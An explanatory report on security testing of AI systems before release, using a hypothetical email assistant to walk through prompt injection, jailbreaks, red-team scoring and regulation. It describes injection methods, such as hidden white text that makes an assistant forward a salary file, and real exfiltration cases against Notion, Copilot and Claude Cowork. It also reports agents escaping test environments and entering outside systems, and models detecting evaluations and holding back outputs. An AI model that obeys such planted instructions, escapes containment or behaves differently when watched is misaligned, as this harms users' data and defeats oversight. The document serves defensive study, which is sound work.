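# Security testing of AI systems before release, and recorded red-team runs as evidence

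## What is a security evaluation before release?

A security evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of whether attackers can make the system break its rules, leak data or take unauthorised actions. Testers usually do this by red-teaming, which means attacking the system, with permission, to find out how it fails. Testing before release lets the developer repair the system before any customer depends on it, and gives the person who approves the release evidence for that decision. A developer may make the test part of a release gate, a point that the system cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. Repairs seldom remove every weakness, and the remaining risk, which someone accepts by approving the release, is called the residual risk.

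The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, a government institute or members of the public. The effort varies. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that OpenAI had 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each over the six months before release. A small firm may have one person test for a handful of possible harms. Legal duties differ from place to place. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice, for instance, give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, a document on risks, tests and safeguards.

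### An email assistant as the target

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a language model that it rents from a larger developer. The assistant reads the user's incoming mail, searches the user's files and can send messages in the user's name. An attacker who knows none of the user's passwords sends an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. The email ends with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to find the private file with the staff salaries and forward it to the attacker's address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the invoice and, if the attack works, sends the salary file to the attacker.

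This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, describes nearly the same attack, except that the scammer gets an email summariser to show the user a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are supposed to process. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

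In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user jailbreaks the email assistant by getting it to write a fraudulent letter.

Security engineers would look first for trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The email assistant has one where a stranger's text enters the model's input alongside the user's request, and another where a message leaves the user's account.

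### Security, capability and benchmarks

In a security evaluation, the AI system is the target of attack. People often confuse this with a capability evaluation, which treats the model as a possible tool for an attacker and tests what it can do, such as finding software flaws, whether or not anyone attacks it.

A good result in a security evaluation is little evidence of a good result in a capability evaluation, or the reverse. The model behind the email assistant might be very bad at writing malware and still reveal the salaries to anyone who hides instructions in white text. Another model might be very good at breaking into computers but have safeguards that few users can get past. Both kinds of test are useful for studying jailbreaks, since a security evaluation can measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and a capability evaluation can measure what a user gains by defeating them.

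Capability also affects which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. A large model may decode and obey a malicious instruction written in base64, but a small model cannot read it, so testing the small model with such attacks would waste time. Better instruction-following, which customers want, can also make a model easier to jailbreak.

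A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs that every model receives in the same form. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, published a trial version of one in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models comparable. Red-teamers give up much of that comparability so that they can follow leads, such as by spending an afternoon on an odd phrasing that partly works. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that its writers had already thought of.

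A benchmark can consist of attacks, so subject matter does not separate the two. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a published test suite, measures whether agents can finish realistic tasks while the data their tools return contains prompt injections. The US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint red-teaming exercise with its British counterpart. It is sensible to use a benchmark this way, as a starting set of attacks that testers build on.

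### Testing the model and testing the product

The larger developer may have attacked its model for months before renting it out, but that testing is of limited help to the email company. The developer tested a model that takes in text and puts out text. The company is about to release a system that combines that model with a prompt, a file search, a mailbox and permission to send email. Only this complete system can leak the salaries, because the model alone has no access to them.

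Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks that work on a bare model may fail against a product, and that products also fail in ways unrelated to the model. In one of their cases, a video-processing service built on generative AI used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a crafted video file to make the service send requests to internal resources that outsiders should never reach. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

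Another operation relied on both the model and ordinary software. The testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They used another injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, then ran the script to extract private user data.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes most current work for testing the model alone and neglecting how it behaves inside an application with real users. The paper proposes that red teams start work at the first design meeting and ask, among other things, whether the product needs AI at all. That is a lot to ask of a test before release, but the narrower point about testing the model within its application is sound. Ofcom reports that companies building applications often run their own tests regardless of what the model's developer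 has done, and considers this particularly important where the developer does not share all its results.

### One exercise from start to finish

The red team begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, how and why. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For the email assistant, the harm is a stolen file. The attacker is a stranger who can send the user email but cannot log in, read the assistant's prompt or change its settings.

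Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a threat model more exactly in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They wrote the definition for jailbreaks, but it also applies to other security tests. It has three parts: a criterion for which responses count as success, a probability distribution over attackers' possible goals, and the conditions under which attackers work, including their resources and information. If one tester assumes the attacker is a stranger and another assumes a disgruntled employee with a login, their results measure different things, even if both report a percentage.

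Next, the team and the company agree on a document that sets out what the team may target, which cybersecurity teams call the rules of engagement. The exercise runs on a copy of the complete product, with a made-up user, made-up files and a mail server that delivers nothing to real addresses. The team may not target the company's employees.

The team then writes 50 attack scenarios, each pairing one malicious email with one ordinary request from the user. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, the team runs each scenario ten times, for a total of 500 attempts. In Microsoft's experience, simple handwritten tricks often work as well as attacks that an algorithm computes from the model's internals, which real attackers rarely have access to. To help run more attacks, PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, generates variations of an attack, sends them and scores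 the responses.

Every attempt produces a recorded run, which is one execution of a test together with its stored inputs, outputs, actions, settings and scores. The main part of the run is the transcript, a step-by-step record of the testers' inputs and the system's outputs and actions.

A scorer, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded. For the email assistant, a short program is enough. The team plants a random string of characters in the salary file, and the program checks whether that string appears in a message to the attacker's address. A scorer that checked only the assistant's reply to the user would miss a file that the assistant sent without mentioning it. A scorer can also be perfectly precise and still be useless because it doesn't measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any response containing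 the word "hibiscus" as a safety failure.

The team uses the scores to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker's goal was reached. In the first round, 60 of the 500 attempts succeed, a rate of 12%. But those 60 successes are spread across 20 of the 50 scenarios, so the rate is 40% if a scenario counts when at least one of its ten attempts succeeds. A company could make its system look safer by publishing only the 12% figure.

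Red-teaming only finds weaknesses, so the company still has to fix them. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip this step because they are eager to launch. The email company adds a rule in ordinary software, outside the model, that makes the assistant ask the user before attaching a file to a message for an address the user has never written to.

The team then retests with the same 50 scenarios, again ten times each.

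| Attack success rate | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| By attempt (500 attempts) | 60 successes, 12% | 10 successes, 2% |
| By scenario (50 scenarios, at least one success in ten tries) | 20 scenarios, 40% | 5 scenarios, 10% |

In all ten attacks that still succeeded, the assistant pasted the salaries into the body of the message, which a rule about attachments did not cover. The company can widen the rule and test again, or someone can accept the residual risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles" and warn that a repair may introduce a new vulnerability. The company therefore keeps the 50 scenarios as a regression suite, a fixed set of known attacks that it runs again after every change.

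The retest has a gap because the team wrote those 50 emails before the new rule existed. A real attacker would find out about the rule and write emails to get round it. An attack designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test than reusing the old emails.

### From war games to the 2023 order

The "red" in "red team" comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues trace the idea from this game through American Cold War simulations to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Penetration testing, which consists of authorised attempts to break into software or a network, became a routine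 service.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI, and Microsoft formally set up its AI red team the same year. The practice spread quickly after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public exercise until then.

The US government adopted the term in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report red-team results to the federal government. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until officials set a better criterion. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)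 issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on four subjects: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence events, and self-replication.

All four are questions about what a model can do, so the best-known legal use of "red-team" was largely about capability evaluations, which partly explains the confusion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order's definition extended well beyond security and covered any structured search for flaws, even one that involved no attack. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the field shortly afterwards and found no settled view of what AI red-teaming meant or how it related to the older practice in cybersecurity. They warned that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security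 theater".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). CyberScoop reported that his June 2026 order keeps federal testing of new models before release largely voluntary.

### Is it just software testing?

In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa argue that AI red-teaming belongs under the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. They grant that the tools differ, but see no reason to build a parallel system for strategy and organisation. They also reserve the term "red-teaming" for tests by third parties, which would exclude most of what developers do.

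Spring and Bawa offer three supporting arguments. First, software has always posed risks to safety. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Second, software has always needed testing against unexpected conditions, as in the braking systems of cars. Third, software has always been unpredictable. The fault in the Therac-25 was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations run, and such errors are hard to reproduce. They also cite Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can establish the non-trivial properties of every program in advance.

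The first two arguments seem right, but the third is weaker. Rice's theorem concerns what a general procedure can decide, and it holds even for deterministic programs. An engineer can eventually find and fix even an elusive race condition, but when a model obeys a hidden instruction, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after a prompt has elicited a harmful response, testers may still not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work.

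Others go further and argue that AI needs its own institutions, with separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They fear that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) take a position in between, arguing that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and that each side lacks what the other has. They draw on a review of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting its conventional software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do in practice (Microsoft's team plainly does both kinds of testing), but reporting habits are unlikely to explain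 such a complete gap.

Sinha and colleagues concede that many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have tried for over a decade to defend classifiers against images altered to fool them, with little progress. But Sinha and colleagues point out that cybersecurity practitioners have faced unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors. Practitioners have learned to block known exploits, make attacks harder and add defences around the weak part.

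The flaws in the email assistant need different kinds of work. The rule about attachments is ordinary software, so an engineer can read it, see that it overlooks the body of the message, and correct it. Testers need repeated trials to measure how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's invoice, and retraining may reduce this behavior without eliminating it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model which receives untrusted input can produce any output. On that assumption, the company's most useful decision is what the assistant may send without asking.

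## Who must test before release, and who only promises to?

The email company ran its 500 attempts voluntarily. Governments have begun to write rules on testing AI before release, but most of those rules apply to the larger developer whose model the company rents. That developer's obligations depend on where it sells. The European Union requires the makers of the most capable models to attack those models and document the results, and it can fine makers that don't. China requires many public chatbots to pass a test before launch. The US federal government asks developers for early access to their models, and developers can refuse, but a bill now before Congress would change that.

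The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Measure | Who is bound | What must be tested | Does release have to wait? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large-scale risks, by methods that include documented attacks | Not expressly | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | The same risks, in a full assessment | Yes | None of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
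| US order of June 2026 | Nobody | Hacking capability, if the developer agrees | No | None |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Developers of "covered" models | Capabilities for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Yes, for up to 60 days | Not yet law |
| California | Large frontier developers | No set test, but they must publish how they assessed catastrophic risks | Only until the report is out | Up to $1 million per violation |
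| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion | Answers to a bank of questions | Yes | Can include suspension of the service |
| UK plans | Nobody, as far as testing goes | Whatever the developer lets the government test | No | None for skipping a test |
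| Australia (bill) | Frontier AI companies | Independent evaluation of their models | Not settled | Not yet law |

Most of these measures concern capability, such as whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network or build a weapon. Officials ask much less often whether an attacker could turn the model against its own user, so a developer could probably do everything in the table and still supply a model that gives an attacker the user's salary file.

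### The European Union

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks and be built into many products. A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread through those products to do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security.

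The Act requires providers of such models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the machines they run on from attackers.

Adversarial testing under Article 55 can evaluate a model's capabilities or its security, provided that the aim is to find and reduce systemic risks. If instructions in a stranger's invoice make one company's assistant leak salaries, that is hardly a systemic risk, but the same attack might be one if it worked in thousands of products built on the same model. The duty to protect the model itself does not cover the single-company case either, because a developer could secure its servers perfectly and still sell a model that follows the instructions in every invoice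 it reads.

The safety chapter of a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires testing before release, which Article 55 doesn't expressly do. A developer that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still fits. It must also write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages these risks, and confirm it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

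artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists adversarial testing as one of several methods signatories can use, along with benchmarks and simulations. Signatories may proceed to release only if they find the risks acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, but they must justify them and leave a margin in case tests missed something or someone gets round the safeguards.

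The safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build on them. But Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to consider the software that a model may be built into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. For the larger developer, this could mean testing its model with a mailbox attached, while the email company has no duty under the chapter.

Developers must comply with Article 55 even if they choose not to sign the Code. They may rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But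 adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to testing. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. Any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must still comply with Article 55.

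The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules come closer to requiring a security evaluation, because a high-risk system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, and its provider must show that it complies before selling it. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

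The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named that set's recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

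If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Developers that ignore a request, answer it misleadingly or obstruct an evaluation risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Auton AI News. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million.

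In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen disclosed them to reporters in Lisbon, as the Portuguese business newspaper ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies. The new questions were about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including more than 700 OpenAI agents that took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

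Those agents did their damage while the companies were testing them. A rule that applies when a model goes on the market comes too late to prevent such accidents. The Code's lighter evaluations, which signatories run throughout a model's development, might reveal the danger earlier, but those tests need containment too.

### The United States

President Trump set current federal policy on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave security agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

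A developer can ask the government whether its model is likely to qualify. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government can also help choose those partners. The period of up to 30 days therefore ends with this limited release, and the public may have to wait longer.

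All of this is optional. By its own terms, the order does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and it sets no penalty for a developer that declines. The tests measure only capability.

The length of the window was disputed before the president signed the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

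On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework for these tests. An official said the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the document, a customer cannot tell what a developer has shown by taking part, or whether any result counts as failing.

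A second legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may still prove close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. The government also has other powers. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic to demand export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. This is a single report from a small site and needs caution. If it is right, the department acted because of the models' weak resistance to attack, which the tests under the June order do not measure.

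On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The one-page accord commits them to internal controls, audits, risk reviews and third-party evaluations. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing".

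Two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, want to make government testing compulsory. They introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes its terms. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend by 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could go ahead.

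The bill is now before two House committees. It goes much further than the June order in compelling developers and adds weapons to the list of dangers, but it still calls for a capability evaluation. A reviewer could find that the larger developer's model would not help someone build a bomb, and clear it for release without trying any prompt injections.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also members of the House, have proposed a broader law. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), their June draft would make developers publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks and submit to audits by independent organisations under the Commerce Department's supervision. It would also override state laws on AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part on audits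 and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments and results, including how much outsiders were involved. The act does not prescribe a test, and the state does not review the results before release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

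New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law covers the email assistant. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or autonomous cyberattacks, and a leaked salary file would do far less harm.

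### China, Britain and Australia

China regulates the public-facing service as well as the model behind it. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for such services. The standard is formally only recommended, but it has more force than a recommendation because companies must satisfy the regulator to register.

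The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that shows how such a test works. It required a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Assessors drew at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the service's answers had to be acceptable. The document also required at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

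This is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, and it measures what a service will say more than what an attacker can make it do. A 90% pass mark is also a poor guide to security, because an attacker can pick the questions that the service fails. With a similar pass mark for attacks, the email assistant would have narrowly failed before its fix, when it resisted 88% of attempts. It would have easily passed afterwards, when it resisted 98%, even though attackers could still get the salaries in 5 of the 50 scenarios.

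On 12 October 2026, the British government announced that it intends to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses are identified and reported, and the serious ones can be properly reviewed. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) mentions no duty to test a model before release. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does test frontier models, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it had resumed this work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI had stopped because the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models.

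Australia is considering stricter rules. Its proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Mills. Parliament has not passed it. Australian officials have argued that voluntary arrangements are not enough, citing an OpenAI agent that got into government files linked to an old data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Neither Australia nor the EU has specified which evaluation methods would satisfy its rules.

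Many developers also have their own safety frameworks, in which they promise to run certain tests and to hold back a model that does badly. A company can rewrite its promises, even just after an unfavorable test result. The EU Code makes this a little harder for its signatories, who must log what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

### Should testing be compulsory?

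Developers can skip a voluntary test, and those that expect a bad result have the most reason to do so. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* draws a comparison with cars, which the US government crash-tests with dummies, publishing the data and setting national safety standards. AI companies promote the work of independent evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

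Voluntary arrangements have nevertheless produced some real access. In September Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI quickly promised the same, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Few inspectors with legal powers get as much access. But the companies can withdraw the offer, and voluntary arrangements don't cover developers that have promised nothing. The British institute's experience shows that access can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with the tester or the developer.

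Gottheimer also argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is persuasive for the dangers his bill covers, because a tester may need classified information to judge whether a model gives useful help with a radiological weapon. It is much less persuasive for security evaluations of ordinary products. The team that attacked the email assistant needed a fake mailbox and a random string of characters, and security clearances would not have improved its results.

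The clearance argument also supports government testing more than it supports making that testing mandatory. Under the June order, the NSA can already help assess models with classified benchmarks if the developer agrees. Someone could accept that only the state can run these tests and still prefer to keep them voluntary. The case for mandatory testing depends on how many developers would refuse, and outsiders have little way of knowing that while the American framework is unpublished.

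Delay is the most common objection. A full review under the bill could take 60 days, twice the window in the June order but less than the 90 days in the May draft. Waiting can also weaken security. The order provides for early access by trusted partners because a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders, and hospitals and water companies go without it during a review. Commenting on the British plans, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed regulation that would harm competitiveness.

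Gottheimer replies that his bill isn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", and its 60-day deadline partly supports him, since a slow agency could not hold up a model indefinitely. But if the reviewers have too few staff to finish in time, the model goes on sale without completing its mandatory test. A government could therefore weaken the law by cutting the reviewers' budget, without repealing it.

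There are good reasons to worry about the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AP reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally, and critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings.

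The bill avoids this problem by giving the reviews to the NSA, a much larger organisation, but the NSA would have to compete with AI companies for people who can test frontier models. Supporters of compulsory reviews can answer that creating the duty would lead to the capacity, because a legislature has little reason to pay for reviewers whom developers are free to turn away. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. Still, if a legislature creates the duty before the capacity, reviews will be late, shallow or both for a time.

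Developers also fear leaks. A reviewer with access to an unreleased model, its training details and the launch plans holds some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, which makes the reviewer a target for spies and may tempt insiders to leak them. The June order promises protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but according to the commentary on Mondaq, officials still had to work out the specifics. These included safeguards for trade secrets and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and give anyone who copies them the model itself.

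The objection that required testing could leak a developer's secrets is weaker when reviewers don't take a copy of the model. They can often attack it through the same kind of connection customers use, or on the developer's premises. The EU is also legally required to keep information it obtains under Article 55 confidential. These measures don't remove the risk, and a reviewer who can only send prompts may miss weaknesses that access to the weights would reveal. But a voluntary review of the same depth would expose the same secrets, so the risk of leaks is mainly a reason to limit what reviewers hold, whether or not the law requires the test.

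The last objection is that a mandatory test may give false assurance. Mills reports research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which frontier models could detect that they were being evaluated and held back dangerous outputs. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told AP that older tests of flight-booking agents checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so it could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. He added that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A law requiring such tests today would have to require methods that experts don't yet trust.

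Voluntary tests have the same flaws, as supporters of mandatory testing can fairly point out, but the flaws matter more in a mandatory test because people may treat an official review as a certificate. The email company might read that the NSA had cleared its supplier's model and decide to skip its own 500 attempts, although the NSA had checked whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks and had never seen the assistant. Publishing the scope and results of each review would reduce that danger. With classified benchmarks, the government can publish only part of this, but it could at least state what the reviewers did not test.

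## Which systems, and which later changes, should call for a test?

The email company has to decide for itself which products to attack before release and when to attack them again. Its engineers will find ways around a rule that requires a full test for every small change, such as moving a button. But if whoever runs the launch decides, the most rushed products will probably get the least testing.

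In most cases, a company can decide whether to test a new system by asking whether strangers can get text into it, whether it holds private data, whether it can act on the outside world, and whether the company can withdraw the release.

The answers should be considered together rather than added into a score. Untrusted content makes the attack possible, while private data and the power to act determine what the attacker gains. A system therefore needs a full security evaluation if it reads untrusted content and can also leak private data or change something that matters. A developer that cannot take a release back should test it even if the other answers look reassuring, because it won't be able to fix flaws found later.

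### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The best-known version of this reasoning is Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

His argument starts from the weakness behind all prompt injection: a model may follow a stranger's instructions as if they came from the operator. If the model can also read private data and send information out, the stranger can get that data.

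Vendors sell filters that they say catch, for example, 95% of such attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. He concludes that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and the system's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

Untrusted content can reach an AI system without anyone making a mistake. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

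Ways out are harder to spot than ways in. Willison has collected dozens of cases on his blog, and several involve exits that hardly look like exits:

- The Notion 3.0 agent had a web search tool that also accepted web addresses. A PDF with hidden white text told the agent to put a client list into an address on the attacker's site and then "search" for it.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, which sounds safe. But those emails could contain images stored on outside servers, so opening one could send data to an attacker.
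- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites by default. Anthropic's own site was on the list, so researchers gave the agent an attacker's access key and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

A product team may therefore be wrong when it says its system cannot send anything out. If the company skips the full test because of that answer, someone should at least try to prove the answer false.

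### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. A session ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. An agent that needs all three in one session should act only with a person's approval or under another reliable check.

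Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant similar to the one in this example. The designer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, give it no access to real private data, or require a person to check new messages before they go to untrusted recipients. The email company adopted only part of the last option, because its own rule covers attachments but not text pasted into a message.

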